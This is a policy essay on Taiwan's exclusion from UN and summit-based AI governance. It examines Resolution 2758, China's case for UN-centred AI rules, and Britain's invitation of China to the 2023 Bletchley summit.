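The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside an annual UN forum on science and technology. Its co-chairs will be Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which recognises Taipei, and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

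Co-chairs have some influence because they choose the main topics, write the summary and, in 2027, run the intergovernmental consultations. Williams could suggest chip supply as a topic or encourage the organisers to accept Taiwanese speakers from universities. But she cannot make Taiwan's government a party to consultations among UN members, and she would need to agree on the topics with Cha, whose government has diplomatic relations with Beijing. Her appointment does not mean she intends to raise Taiwan.

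The UN has not yet published the registration rules for New York. It could keep the Geneva arrangements or ask for different documents.

### Taiwanese passports and organisations at UN events

In Geneva, participants had to supply "a valid passport or national identity document". Taiwanese citizens have both, and the registration page did not specify which governments' documents were acceptable, so a Taiwanese passport appeared to meet the written requirement.

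UN staff have not always accepted Taiwanese passports. In October 2021 Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said that Taiwanese scientists, technical experts, students and others could not enter the UN or take part in its activities because of the passports they held. The US government supports Taiwan's participation, and Blinken was describing a general practice, not a particular meeting. His statement gives Taiwanese applicants reason to expect trouble, but it does not establish what happened to any who registered for the Dialogue almost five years later.

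An organisation's name could cause a similar problem. A letter from National Taiwan University, for example, has "Taiwan" at the top, and some international bodies have insisted on other names for Taiwan's delegations. The published instructions did not require a university to change its name or describe itself as Chinese, but they included no guarantee that the organisers would accept the name as it stood.

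The ITU's AI for Good summit took place at Palexpo from 7 to 10 July 2026, overlapping with the Dialogue by a day. Participants had to register for each event separately, so a Taiwanese company could have attended one without the other. Journalists could use a single ITU accreditation for both events and a third UN meeting that week, but they had to prove that they worked for a news organisation. As with the Dialogue, the written requirements do not show whether staff accepted Taiwanese documents.

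Entry could be harder in New York. Palexpo is an exhibition centre that the UN used for a few days, but if the 2027 Dialogue takes place inside UN headquarters, visitors will have to get past the UN's own security staff at its permanent entrance, where any standing instruction about Taiwanese passports would apply.

### An example: a researcher with evidence on chip supply

An economist at a university in Taipei who had studied how a major earthquake or power shortage in Taiwan would affect the supply of AI accelerators could not present the findings at a UN hearing, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue holds hearings for expert evidence. The economist would have to find another way to bring the findings to the UN's attention.

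Publishing a study is the simplest way for Taiwanese researchers to contribute. The panel's job is to assess existing research, and its members can cite a paper from Taiwan as they would any other. UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, so the scientists on the panel would decide whether to cite it. The subject has to be civilian, though, because the resolution excludes military uses of AI. A study of earthquakes would fit, but the panel might find one about a naval blockade harder to use.

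The economist could also write directly to the panel's members. The resolution allows them to "consult informally with external experts", with no condition on nationality or affiliation. A video call would not require a passport check. This looks like the best route for someone with detailed technical knowledge, but there is no application process, and the members may never reply.

The economist could send a written submission to the Dialogue. The UN accepts these from individuals as well as governments and organisations, so the university would not have to be involved. The deadline for Geneva was 30 April 2026, and the UN plans to open a submission portal before each meeting. The submission would face a lot of competition, as the organisers received 1,532 the first time.

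Attending in person would be less certain. If the Geneva rules still apply in New York, the university would write a letter of nomination and the economist would upload a passport. An official might query the passport or the university's name at that stage. Once registered, the economist could ask to speak in a thematic discussion or find a partner to host a side event. A side event may be more realistic than a place in the plenary, since Geneva had 59 of them.

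A government that recognises Taipei might be able to include the economist in its own delegation. The Geneva instructions asked states to list their delegates but did not say that each had to be a citizen. The economist could then attend through Palau's mission, for example, but would represent Palau, and the organisers would still want to see a passport.

The economist cannot join the panel until at least 2029, unless the General Assembly changes the rules. Nor can the economist present the study as the official assessment of Taiwan's government, even if a ministry in Taipei paid for it and fully agrees with it. At the New York consultations, UN member states could discuss the findings and propose wording based on them, but officials from Taipei would have to ask one of those states to do so for them.

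## Beijing's case, and the dispute over Resolution 2758

China argues that Taiwan, as part of China, has no right to separate representation in intergovernmental bodies. It also argues that governments should deal with AI mainly through the UN, because every state has a voice there. Both arguments affect Taiwan's place in AI governance, but a person could accept either one and reject the other. Chinese officials tend to make the first in papers on Resolution 2758, the 1971 decision that gave China's UN seat to the People's Republic, and the second in proposals on AI.

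### Why Beijing says it already represents Taiwan

The fullest official version of the argument about representation is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025). The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. China was a founding member of the UN in 1945, under the name Republic of China. Japan's defeat that year settled that Taiwan belonged to China.
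2. In 1949 a new government replaced the old one within the same state, and China's territory stayed the same.
3. The UN accepts representatives only from sovereign states, and China is one state.
4. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government of the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative.
5. Beijing therefore represents all of China at the UN, including Taiwan, and Taiwan has no right to send representatives of its own.

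The resolution supplies only the statement about who represents China. The claim that China includes Taiwan comes from Beijing's account of 1945 and 1949, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Chinese officials base their account of 1945 on wartime declarations. In Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning cited the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which China, the United States and Britain said that Japan must restore Taiwan to China. On 1949, *联大第2758号决议权威不容撼动* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, relies on the legal difference between a new government and a new state. A new government inherits all of the old one's territory and its UN membership, so on this view neither was divided in 1949.

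The resolution never mentions Taiwan, which is the obvious objection to Beijing's reading. The ministry replies that by 1971 the government in Taipei had no authority to act for China, so the Assembly could not call Taipei's delegates representatives of the Republic of China without conceding the point in dispute. It says that "representatives of the Taiwan authorities" would also have been wrong, presumably because the phrase implied that Taiwan had held a seat of its own. The Assembly's wording, "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", avoided both problems. If this is right, the omission results from the one-China principle, and Taipei cannot use it to support its case.

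The 1971 debate also gives Beijing some support. In an opinion piece for the Cyprus Mail, Xin (2025) quoted Chiang's delegate as saying that Taiwan was Chinese territory. At the time, both governments claimed to be the government of a China that included the island, so a diplomat voting that October could reasonably have assumed that "China" meant both sides of the strait.

Beijing's argument is weaker where it relies on the American proposal to seat both governments. The ministry says that Resolution 2758 "completely precluded" two Chinas, but by the ministry's own account the Assembly never voted on that proposal, which lapsed once the resolution passed. The Assembly did vote to expel Chiang's delegates, but they sat as China's representatives, so it could expel them without deciding whether Taiwan might later have a place of its own.

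### The reply that the Assembly settled only China's seat

Britain gave its interpretation on 12 December 2024, in the second of the two answers Alton published. Chapman, the Foreign Office minister, said the resolution gave China's seat to the People's Republic alone. In her government's view, it left Taiwan's status open and should not prevent Taiwan's meaningful participation in international organisations.

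The United States takes much the same view. In March 2025, the Taipei Times quoted a State Department spokesperson as saying that the resolution does not restrict how governments deal with Taiwan or rule out its meaningful participation in the UN system. A year later, the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told a congressional hearing that supporting such participation was one of his mission's core tasks. He also accused China of deliberately misusing the resolution, according to Liberty Times' *美官員：持續挺台國際參與 反對北京扭曲2758決議* (2026).

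Both governments claim only that the resolution does not stop the UN from admitting Taiwanese as observers or guests, or another government from inviting them. That is easier to defend than the claim that Taiwan is a state or should be a UN member, which neither makes. Other parts of American policy look less settled. Bonnie Glaser, writing for Brookings (2026), called the Trump administration's commitment to all elements of the one-China policy uncertain. She noted that in February 2025 the State Department removed the sentence "we do not support Taiwan independence" from its fact sheet on Taiwan. The removal would worry Beijing more than London's or Washington's views on observers, but it does not change how Washington interprets the resolution.

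Taipei goes further than either. The government's *Taiwan's rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (2022) describes Taiwan as a sovereign, independent country and says that only its elected government can represent its people in the UN system. The foreign ministry repeated this position for the resolution's 55th anniversary, as reported in UDN's *外交部：2758號決議未提及台灣 聯合國勿配合中國* (2026). In response to Beijing's account of 1945, it argued that the San Francisco peace treaty with Japan superseded the Cairo Declaration and did not give Taiwan to the People's Republic, which has never governed the island. It also argued that Taiwan's first direct presidential election, in 1996, completed a change in whom the government in Taipei represents. This is Taipei's answer to the awkward quotation from Chiang's delegate, since the government he spoke for claimed all of China and today's is accountable only to voters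 in Taiwan.

The ministry listed foreign supporters of its interpretation, including the United States, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union. The list is weaker than it looks because it combines governments with parliaments, whose motions need not commit their governments to anything. The EU's recent statement is more useful to Taipei. According to the ministry, the EU said that the resolution transferred China's representation from Chiang's delegates to those of the People's Republic and that it does not contain the word "Taiwan".

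Jacques deLisle, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, made the most detailed legal argument against Beijing's interpretation in a talk in February 2025. He argued that if the General Assembly had tried to settle Taiwan's status in 1971, as Beijing says it did, it would have exceeded its authority. The Assembly can admit a new member state only together with the Security Council, and neither the Charter nor UN practice lets it decide who owns disputed territory. Since 1950, the UN has held that each member decides for itself which states and governments to recognise.

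He also pointed out that more than 30 members seem to have treated the vote as a question of credentials, meaning which government's delegates should sit in an existing seat. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives a similar account of the 1971 debate. According to its summary, Beijing's supporters mainly argued that the Assembly was only deciding who was entitled to China's seat, not admitting a new member or expelling an old one.

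The two sides therefore agree about what the Assembly voted on, but disagree about what "China" included. Beijing treats the shared assumption of 1971 as part of the decision. Its critics reply that the Assembly did not decide a question that nobody had put to it. The critics' reading of the resolution is stronger, since a body doesn't usually settle a question by assuming an answer. But even if the Assembly left Taiwan's status open, it doesn't follow that Taiwan is a state, and Beijing has a separate argument on that point.

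### The argument from what other governments do

Beijing's other argument rests on its agreements with other states, not on the text of Resolution 2758. According to People's Daily, 183 states have affirmed the one-China principle in these agreements and may not now deny a position on which they have acted for decades. This is an argument from estoppel, the legal rule that a state cannot simply abandon a position it has led others to rely on.

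Estoppel can hold a government only to what it has said. deLisle called Beijing's claim about these states exaggerated, because some endorse the one-China principle and others have carefully avoided doing so. Britain and the United States have one-China policies that stop short of the principle, so inviting Taiwanese officials to a meeting does not contradict their stated positions. The argument is stronger against a government that has fully endorsed the principle.

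DeLisle's interviewer cited the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, as finding that 119 states back China's claim to sovereignty over Taiwan and that about 70 support "all efforts" to unify the two, a phrase that does not rule out force. In September 2024, 53 African states joined a similar statement of support for unification at a summit in Beijing.

DeLisle considered this accumulation of support China's stronger argument. Under the usual modern test, a state needs a territory, a population, a government and the capacity to conduct relations with other states, but not anyone's recognition. Taiwan easily meets the first three conditions but is weaker in formal foreign relations, and every organisation that excludes it adds to that weakness. He argued that a vote could not make Taiwan Chinese territory, but that exclusion can gradually erode its claim to be a state.

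This helps to explain why Beijing objects even to modest participation. People's Daily dismisses talk of "meaningful participation" as a way round the resolution, and Wang (2025), in *Chinese Ambassador to Canada Wang Di Publishes a Byline Article*, accused unnamed forces of helping Taipei seek more "diplomatic space". Observer status at an AI summit has little legal value alone, but Beijing has reason to see it as further evidence that Taiwan conducts its own foreign relations.

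Taiwan's status also affects how the law on war applies. If Taiwan is part of China, Beijing can describe an attack as putting down a secession and foreign help for Taiwan as interference. The same attack may be an unlawful use of force if Taiwan is a state or something close to one, and other states may then lawfully help defend it. Taiwan Today's *Taiwan denounces China for distorting UN Resolution 2758* (2025) reports that Taipei's foreign ministry accused Beijing of using its position paper to create a legal basis for invasion. The position paper does not threaten an attack, but its claim that Taiwan is part of China would help Beijing justify one legally.

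Nothing in Beijing's case legally requires the host of an AI summit to exclude Taiwan. Resolution 2758 applies to the UN and its related organisations, and the summits are not part of that system. China also sits with Taiwan in APEC and the World Trade Organization, so Beijing accepts separate representation for Taiwan in some international bodies. At a summit, Beijing's case rests on a political claim about Taiwan that each host can accept or reject.

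### What the UN's officials and lawyers have done

Beijing's interpretation has far more practical support inside the UN than the legal arguments would suggest. Within a few years of the vote, the Secretariat began to apply the resolution beyond government delegates. A collection of UN legal opinions from the early 1970s cites the resolution in connection with the Secretary-General's decision to withdraw press accreditation from the "Central News Agency of China", Taipei's news agency, whose correspondents were reporting on the UN and did not claim to represent a government there.

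Two later opinions from the UN's Office of Legal Affairs matter more to the current dispute. One contains the sentence that China now quotes most often, that the UN considers Taiwan "a province of China with no separate status". deLisle explained that this opinion arose from a minor dispute. Nauru, then an ally of Taipei, had submitted a human-rights report that thanked the Republic of China (Taiwan) for its help, and China objected to the name. The lawyers declined to impose any wording on member states' documents, which left China's objection unmet.

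The other opinion, from 2010, concerned whether someone could enter a meeting under the UN convention on discrimination against women on a Taiwanese passport. The lawyers wrote that since 1971 the UN had treated Taiwan "for all purposes" as an integral part of the People's Republic. This is the closest known precedent for the passport checks at the Global Dialogue. According to deLisle, however, UN staff have sometimes accepted Taiwanese passports and sometimes refused them.

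DeLisle treats the sweeping sentences in both opinions as dicta, remarks that go beyond what the lawyers needed to answer the question. The opinions govern UN documents and access to UN premises, and he doubts that UN officials could decide Taiwan's status outside the organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs instead presents the statements as the UN's consistent legal position. Li (2025), in *Chinese Consul General in Belfast Li Nan Publishes a Signed Article*, told Irish News readers that the UN "clearly defines" Taiwan as a province of China.

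Senior UN officials have sometimes spoken in the same way. When Taiwan's allies submitted its membership application in 2007, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that Resolution 2758 made the application legally impossible to receive. *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* (Wu and Lin, 2024) reports that a UN spokesperson, asked about Taiwan in May 2024, cited the 1971 resolution and referred to "our standing on Taiwan as a province of China".

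Drun and Glaser (2022), in *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access*, blame a campaign by Beijing to change how people interpret the resolution. Taiwan's foreign ministry helped fund their study and a later one, the German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*. The funding is a reason to check the studies' claims against other sources. DeLisle describes a similar drift in interpretation, though he has also written with Glaser. He attributes it partly to Chinese pressure on secretaries-general and partly to the number of Chinese nationals on the UN's staff. He said many UN employees who are not lawyers believe that the resolution made Taiwan part of China.

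This belief may matter more than the law to a Taiwanese professor trying to register for a UN meeting on AI, because the person checking the form is unlikely to ask whether a sentence from 2010 was a dictum.

### What China proposes for AI

China's argument for the UN starts from a different problem, that few countries have any influence over advanced AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, called for developing countries to have more say, supported discussion within the UN of an international body for AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In an action plan published in July 2025, China described the UN as the main channel and supported creating the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue.

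The strongest form of Beijing's argument is that AI will affect every country, but if a small club of advanced countries governs it, the governments left outside would have to live with rules and technical standards they had no part in writing. Only ten governments and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and the safety institute network has only ten members, whereas all 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue. Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN's Scientific Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the rest of the world.

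Developing countries also seem to want something different from what the safety institutes offer. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and others to rank their priorities. Only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Chinese officials address that demand directly. At the New Delhi summit, vice-minister Chen Jiachang promised to work on a UN resolution on AI capacity-building and to support AI development in the global South, according to I-AIIG.

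China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it a year later. Experts at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said the launch was more about optics than clear commitments. An organisation with 29 founders is also in some tension with the argument that AI rules should come from a body where every state has a voice, although China could answer that the organisation is meant to spread the technology and would remain open to other countries.

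The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' position paper on Resolution 2758 does not mention AI. Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 action plan appears to mention Taiwan, and I-AIIG's summary of Chen's speech does not mention it. This silence on Taiwan is not evidence of flexibility. A Chinese official who regards the island as a province has no reason to discuss a separate seat for it, and a body open only to sovereign states would exclude Taiwan without naming it.

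China's claim that every state has a voice at the UN also depends on the first argument. If Taiwan is part of China, the Global Dialogue is as universal as China says, and Beijing represents Taiwan's 23 million people, although the government they elect does not instruct China's diplomats. Someone who thinks Taiwan is a state, or who cares more about whether people are represented than whether states are, will find the UN less inclusive than China claims.

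### Whether China's preference for the UN depends on Taiwan

Beijing would have good reasons to favour the UN even if it had no dispute with Taipei. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries, which tend to support China, as deLisle noted. China has no comparable advantage in the G7, to which it does not belong, or in a network whose members include the United States, Britain and Japan.

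Chinese suspicion of those groups appears even in an analysis that never mentions Taiwan. Shortly before the safety institute network met in San Francisco, Gao (2024) assessed the meeting in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻*, written for a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University. Gao expected joint testing and common standards to bring some benefits, but warned that Western countries might form an exclusive technological bloc, with an inner circle that shared information and an outer one that faced technical barriers. The warning is one researcher's view rather than government policy, but it closely matches the 2023 Initiative's objection to exclusive groups.

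China's choice of forums also suggests that keeping Taiwan out is not the main purpose of its AI diplomacy. Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 summit of APEC, where Taiwan is a full member as Chinese Taipei. As APEC's host in 2026, China scheduled a ministerial meeting on digital technology and AI. Beijing is evidently able to discuss AI in a body that includes Taiwan, at least where an agreed name and long-standing rules limit what Taiwan's presence implies about its status.

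There is some evidence on the other side. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper on China's Cooperation with the United Nations* (2021) discusses Resolution 2758 immediately after the UN's founding. The ministry's 2025 paper describes a challenge to the resolution as a challenge to the UN's authority. People's Daily credits developing countries with Beijing's 1971 victory. For Beijing, the UN is where those countries' votes removed Taipei and still make its return unlikely. The more AI governance moves to the UN, the less often China has to argue with summit hosts about inviting Taiwan.

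That is a real advantage, but the votes and the distrust of Western-led groups are enough to explain the preference. The Taiwan issue explains only why China insists on deciding how, and under what name, Taiwanese officials may attend meetings with Chinese officials.

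## The case for putting China's attendance first

If China will attend a meeting only on its own terms for Taiwan, a host may still think those terms worth accepting, usually because a forum on AI safety fails at its main task when a leading AI developer is absent. British ministers and researchers made that argument in 2023 to defend inviting China to Bletchley Park. They did not apply it to Taiwan, and the main statements defending the invitation do not mention Taiwan.

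### Why Britain invited China

A week before the summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), defended inviting China in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He argued that AI "does not respect borders", so Britain could not protect its people alone, and that no strategy would be serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said inviting it was the right decision, though not an easy one.

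The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, had already discussed the question at a small expert workshop. Garfinkel and Heim described the reasoning of several participants in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, without claiming a consensus. These participants argued that China could eventually build high-risk models whatever other countries did, because American limits on chip exports would probably only delay it. If China then adopted lax safety policies, every other state would be less secure. They concluded that global rules that left China out would probably fail.

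The participants also argued that 2023 was a good time to involve China, because it was still forming its AI policy and a government is more likely to adopt rules that it helped to write. The OECD and the G7 would leave China out by default, and the UN, which includes it, might struggle to make progress. Some participants therefore thought that the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. That now looks too pessimistic, since China has attended every later summit and has two experts on the UN's Scientific Panel.

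A commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) added the military argument that, without joint rules on AI with both civil and military uses, no country could risk slowing its own military development. But Darren Jones, a Labour MP who also wanted China to attend, conceded in UKTN (2023) that tension between Washington and Beijing would keep military AI off the summit's agenda.

### How strong China's AI is

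This case assumes that China is a leading AI developer. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told MPs that it was second in the world in AI, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Garfinkel and Heim called it the "third major AI power". But China's best-known chatbot, Baidu's ErnieBot, was clearly behind at the time. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology, told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed ErnieBot even in Chinese.

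That comparison is long out of date. According to Tang, models based on R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released openly, were among those that dominated discussion at the Paris summit in February 2025. The UN panel's figures on computing power also support the premise, because China's share, though only a fifth of the American one, is larger than that of all remaining countries combined.

Computing power is an indirect measure of the quality of a country's models, so these figures cannot show how many months separate the best Chinese and American systems. But the safety argument holds even if the Chinese systems are behind. A model some way behind the leader could still help someone plan a cyberattack, and nobody can recall a model after its developer has released it openly.

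### What the organisers conceded

The last step in the argument is that a forum has to accept some conditions to get China to come. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), an article the London think tank published two days before the summit, came closest to making this point. It described China as interested in taking part, "but not without conditions", and noted that China might still withdraw at the last minute. It was referring to a dispute over chips, on which Washington had just tightened its export controls. The article does not mention Taiwan.

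Britain made concessions to have China at the summit. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the event, told MPs that the organisers had to keep the Bletchley Declaration "relatively high-level" because China's views differed so much from those of Britain and the United States. Ministers also kept the subject narrow. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, told City AM (*UK minister*) that the talks would cover safety but not technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies.

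Garfinkel and Heim list several drawbacks of inviting China: other participants might lose enthusiasm, disagreements might make the meeting less productive, and people might speak less freely with Chinese officials in the room. They do not mention harm to an absent third party such as Taiwan. Someone who argues that China's attendance justifies excluding Taiwan is extending their argument, and has to show separately that China makes Taiwan's exclusion a condition of attending.

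### The case against inviting China at all

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October 2023 asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. In passages quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and pointed out that Britain had removed the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks over similar concerns. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quoted her as saying that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit.

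Air Street Press, the publication of a London venture capital firm, made a longer case before the summit. It argued first that China regulates AI mainly to control information. For example, Chinese rules on generative AI require content to reflect "Socialist Core Values". It added that the state's use of AI against Uyghurs in Xinjiang suggested that the state would not follow the limits it sets for companies. Second, it argued that China tries to make international bodies serve its own purposes. At the ITU, China had reportedly made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted as instructed.

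The publication's third argument was that experts in democracies did not yet agree on what AI governance should cover, so their governments should settle that among themselves before admitting an adversary with a clear plan. This directly answers the GovAI participants, who feared that China would reject rules written without it. If both claims are true, a host has to choose between a clearer agreement among fewer countries and a vaguer one that includes China.

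The specialists Henshall interviewed disagreed about how far cooperation could go. Robert Trager of Oxford University pointed to the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, replied that American diplomats often find that China puts its rivalry with Washington ahead of shared problems such as climate change.

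In *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, Horsfall conceded that Truss might be right about China's reliability but still supported the invitation, arguing that global problems of this kind cannot be solved without China's agreement. This is a fair reply to an objection about trust, but it doesn't answer Air Street Press's objection that China would shape the agreement itself.

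Taiwan is missing from this side of the debate as well. Air Street Press did not propose inviting Taipei in China's place, nor did Truss in the quoted passages of her letter.

### Two rooms on the second day at Bletchley

In the end, Britain invited China to part of the summit. On 2 November, the second day, Sunak chaired a session on testing new AI models with a smaller group of governments and the main Western developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments as Britain, nine other countries and the European Union. The same group adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. It did not include the other 18 countries at Bletchley, among them China.

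Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister China had sent, did not appear at that day's public events or in the group photograph. Journalists asked why, but British officials would not explain. On 3 November his ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Pandaily's *Chinese Representatives Attend the AI Safety Summit* also reported that he attended on both days and held talks with other delegations.

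Some accounts then placed Wu at the wrong meetings, or at least at more senior ones than he attended. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, placed him at "closed-door government leaders' meetings".

Clifford gave a clearer account five days later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He told MPs that the summit had two parallel tracks. Sunak's was for "like-minded" countries only, while Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, in which China took a full part. The UK government's published summary of the day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), fits this account, recording that Donelan's group discussed a planned scientific report on AI, the subject Clifford said had occupied the ministers. The Chinese ministry had also spoken of a ministerial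 meeting, so its account is compatible with Clifford's. The main discrepancy is that Britain was publicly silent at the time.

The reason China had no part in the testing agreement is less certain. Reuters mentioned speculation that Britain had kept quiet about Wu because China did not back the agreement, and the Chinese ministry declined to explain its position. Clifford denied any disagreement and said the organisers had decided early on that discussing such intrusive security testing with China would never be appropriate. He was defending an event he had helped to run, but his account is consistent with what Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told Bloomberg TV on the first day, that some sessions might not be appropriate for China to join.

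Clifford's other reason for leaving China out of testing was that Chinese developers did not serve customers abroad and Western developers did not serve customers in China. That reason has become weaker, since people outside China can download an open model such as R1 and run it themselves.

In September, the state-run China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) objected to a partial role for China at Bletchley. China then accepted one and signed the declaration. The episode suggests that a host has some room to set its own terms, though a newspaper's complaint is not the same as a government's negotiating position.

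### What China's attendance has produced

Donelan told MPs a week after the summit that China had proved the doubters wrong by attending, signing and agreeing to keep collaborating. The claim about continued collaboration has held up in part. China has kept attending and signed the Paris statement, but it did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks.

The summit declarations are not binding, so China's signatures commit it to very little. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) criticised the 799-word Paris text for focusing on economic opportunity and doing almost nothing for safety. Neither that text nor the Bletchley Declaration obliges China to test or restrict a model, or to tell other governments about it. Because China promised so little, Truss's prediction that it would break its word is hard to check.

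The scientific work has lasted longer. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023). The plan in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) already included the advisory panel, and China later nominated an adviser to it. This is the clearest case of China following through on a summit commitment. It is not known whether the report has changed Chinese policy.

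Some of that contact might have happened anyway. Garfinkel and Heim noted before the summit that prominent Chinese academics had signed an international statement on the risks of AI. The summits also gave Beijing itself a way to name an adviser, which is harder to arrange between universities.

China also gained a platform at Bletchley, where its delegation urged a larger role for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. In his speech, Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls.

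The practical work on testing grew out of Sunak's session, which China did not attend. The governments in that session were also behind the Seoul statement that led to the safety institute network. This counts against the claim that a safety forum without China fails at its main task, at least if that task includes learning how to test models. But the testing work doesn't help with the risk from Chinese models, which was the reason for inviting China.

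### What Taiwan's presence could have cost

If Britain had seated officials from Taipei at Bletchley and Beijing had stayed away in response, the summit would have lost China's signature and Wu's talks with other delegations. The report might also have lost its Chinese adviser, since the countries at the summit nominated the panel. The testing agreement and the later network would probably have gone ahead, because neither needed China's consent.

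Taiwanese officials could have joined Sunak's session without sitting in the same room as Wu. Clifford said the session was for countries with shared values and long-standing security cooperation, working with companies that operated in their jurisdictions. Taiwan partly fits that description. Western AI companies serve users there, but Britain has no formal security relationship with it. Beijing might still have objected to Taiwan being anywhere on the summit's guest list.

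The evidence that China would have stayed away is indirect. Its attendance was uncertain until the last few days because of the chip dispute, so the organisers had good reason to avoid another quarrel. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that RightsCon, a digital rights conference, had to cancel its 2026 meeting in Zambia after Chinese diplomats pressed the government to bar Taiwanese civil-society representatives. That case suggests that a host could lose a whole event even over participants who were not officials. But Zambia may have been easier to pressure than Britain would have been.

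An example from South Korea counts against this argument. In March 2024 South Korea hosted the Summit for Democracy, where Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, appeared in an unannounced video and offered to help make AI safe, the Taipei Times reported. China objected to South Korea's handling of the event but still sent a delegation to the AI summit in Seoul two months later. China was not taking part in the democracy summit and so could not withdraw from it. The example therefore shows only that a dispute over Taiwan at one meeting did not keep China away from the same host's next one.

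The closest evidence on whether Taiwanese participation keeps China away comes from the AI summits. China attended both the Paris summit, where Tang was present, and the New Delhi summit, where Taiwanese experts were present. An official delegation from Taipei would be a harder test, but no AI summit is known to have seated one.

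## Taiwan's case for a seat, and the case for working through other groups

Taiwan's government campaigns every year for a place in the UN system, and in September 2026 its deputy digital minister extended its complaint about exclusion to AI. Others in Taiwan care more about what it can contribute from outside than about what the UN will allow. The government both seeks a seat and works from outside. Taiwan needs a summit host or UN members to grant it a seat, but it can do much of the outside work without anyone's permission.

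### What Taipei asks for

The deputy minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, spoke in New York on 29 September, while world leaders were in the city for the General Assembly, at a seminar organised by Taiwan's representative office and the US-Taiwan Business Council. The seminar was called "AI For Good", which is also the name of the UN's AI summit. According to UDN's *侯宜秀聯大周邊會議專題演講 籲理念相近夥伴共塑「AI 向善」未來* (2026), Hou said that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips and AI servers, but that a misreading of Resolution 2758 keeps it out of the UN system. She called the exclusion a huge loss for trusted AI supply chains and for AI safety worldwide.

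Hou spent most of the speech on what Taiwan has to offer. She argued that every government has to work out how to spread AI widely and how to use it safely, and that Taiwan has experience of both as a democracy. She mentioned a new AI law and a programme that brings AI to rural schools, farms and care homes. UDN does not report her asking for a place on the Scientific Panel, in the Global Dialogue or at the next summit. She ended by offering to work with the United States, like-minded countries and anyone else who wants trustworthy AI.

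Taiwan's foreign ministry makes the formal appeal to the UN. At the launch of the 2026 campaign on 1 September, Vice Foreign Minister Ger Baushuan called on the UN to find ways to include Taiwan so that it could contribute to the UN's development goals. The ministry planned to ask the UN ambassadors of Taiwan's diplomatic allies to write jointly to the Secretary-General and to speak up for Taiwan in the General Debate. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026) does not mention AI, so AI seems to have had little part in the launch.

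Chips featured more in an earlier campaign, in which Taiwanese living abroad put a "Chip in with Taiwan" advertisement on billboards in Times Square. Taiwan Today also reported that Lee Yuh-jye, an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, held a public discussion in New York about how Taiwan could contribute to AI.

### Fairness, expertise and chips

Officials often appeal to fairness, expertise and chips in the same speech, but not all of these arguments support a seat for the government.

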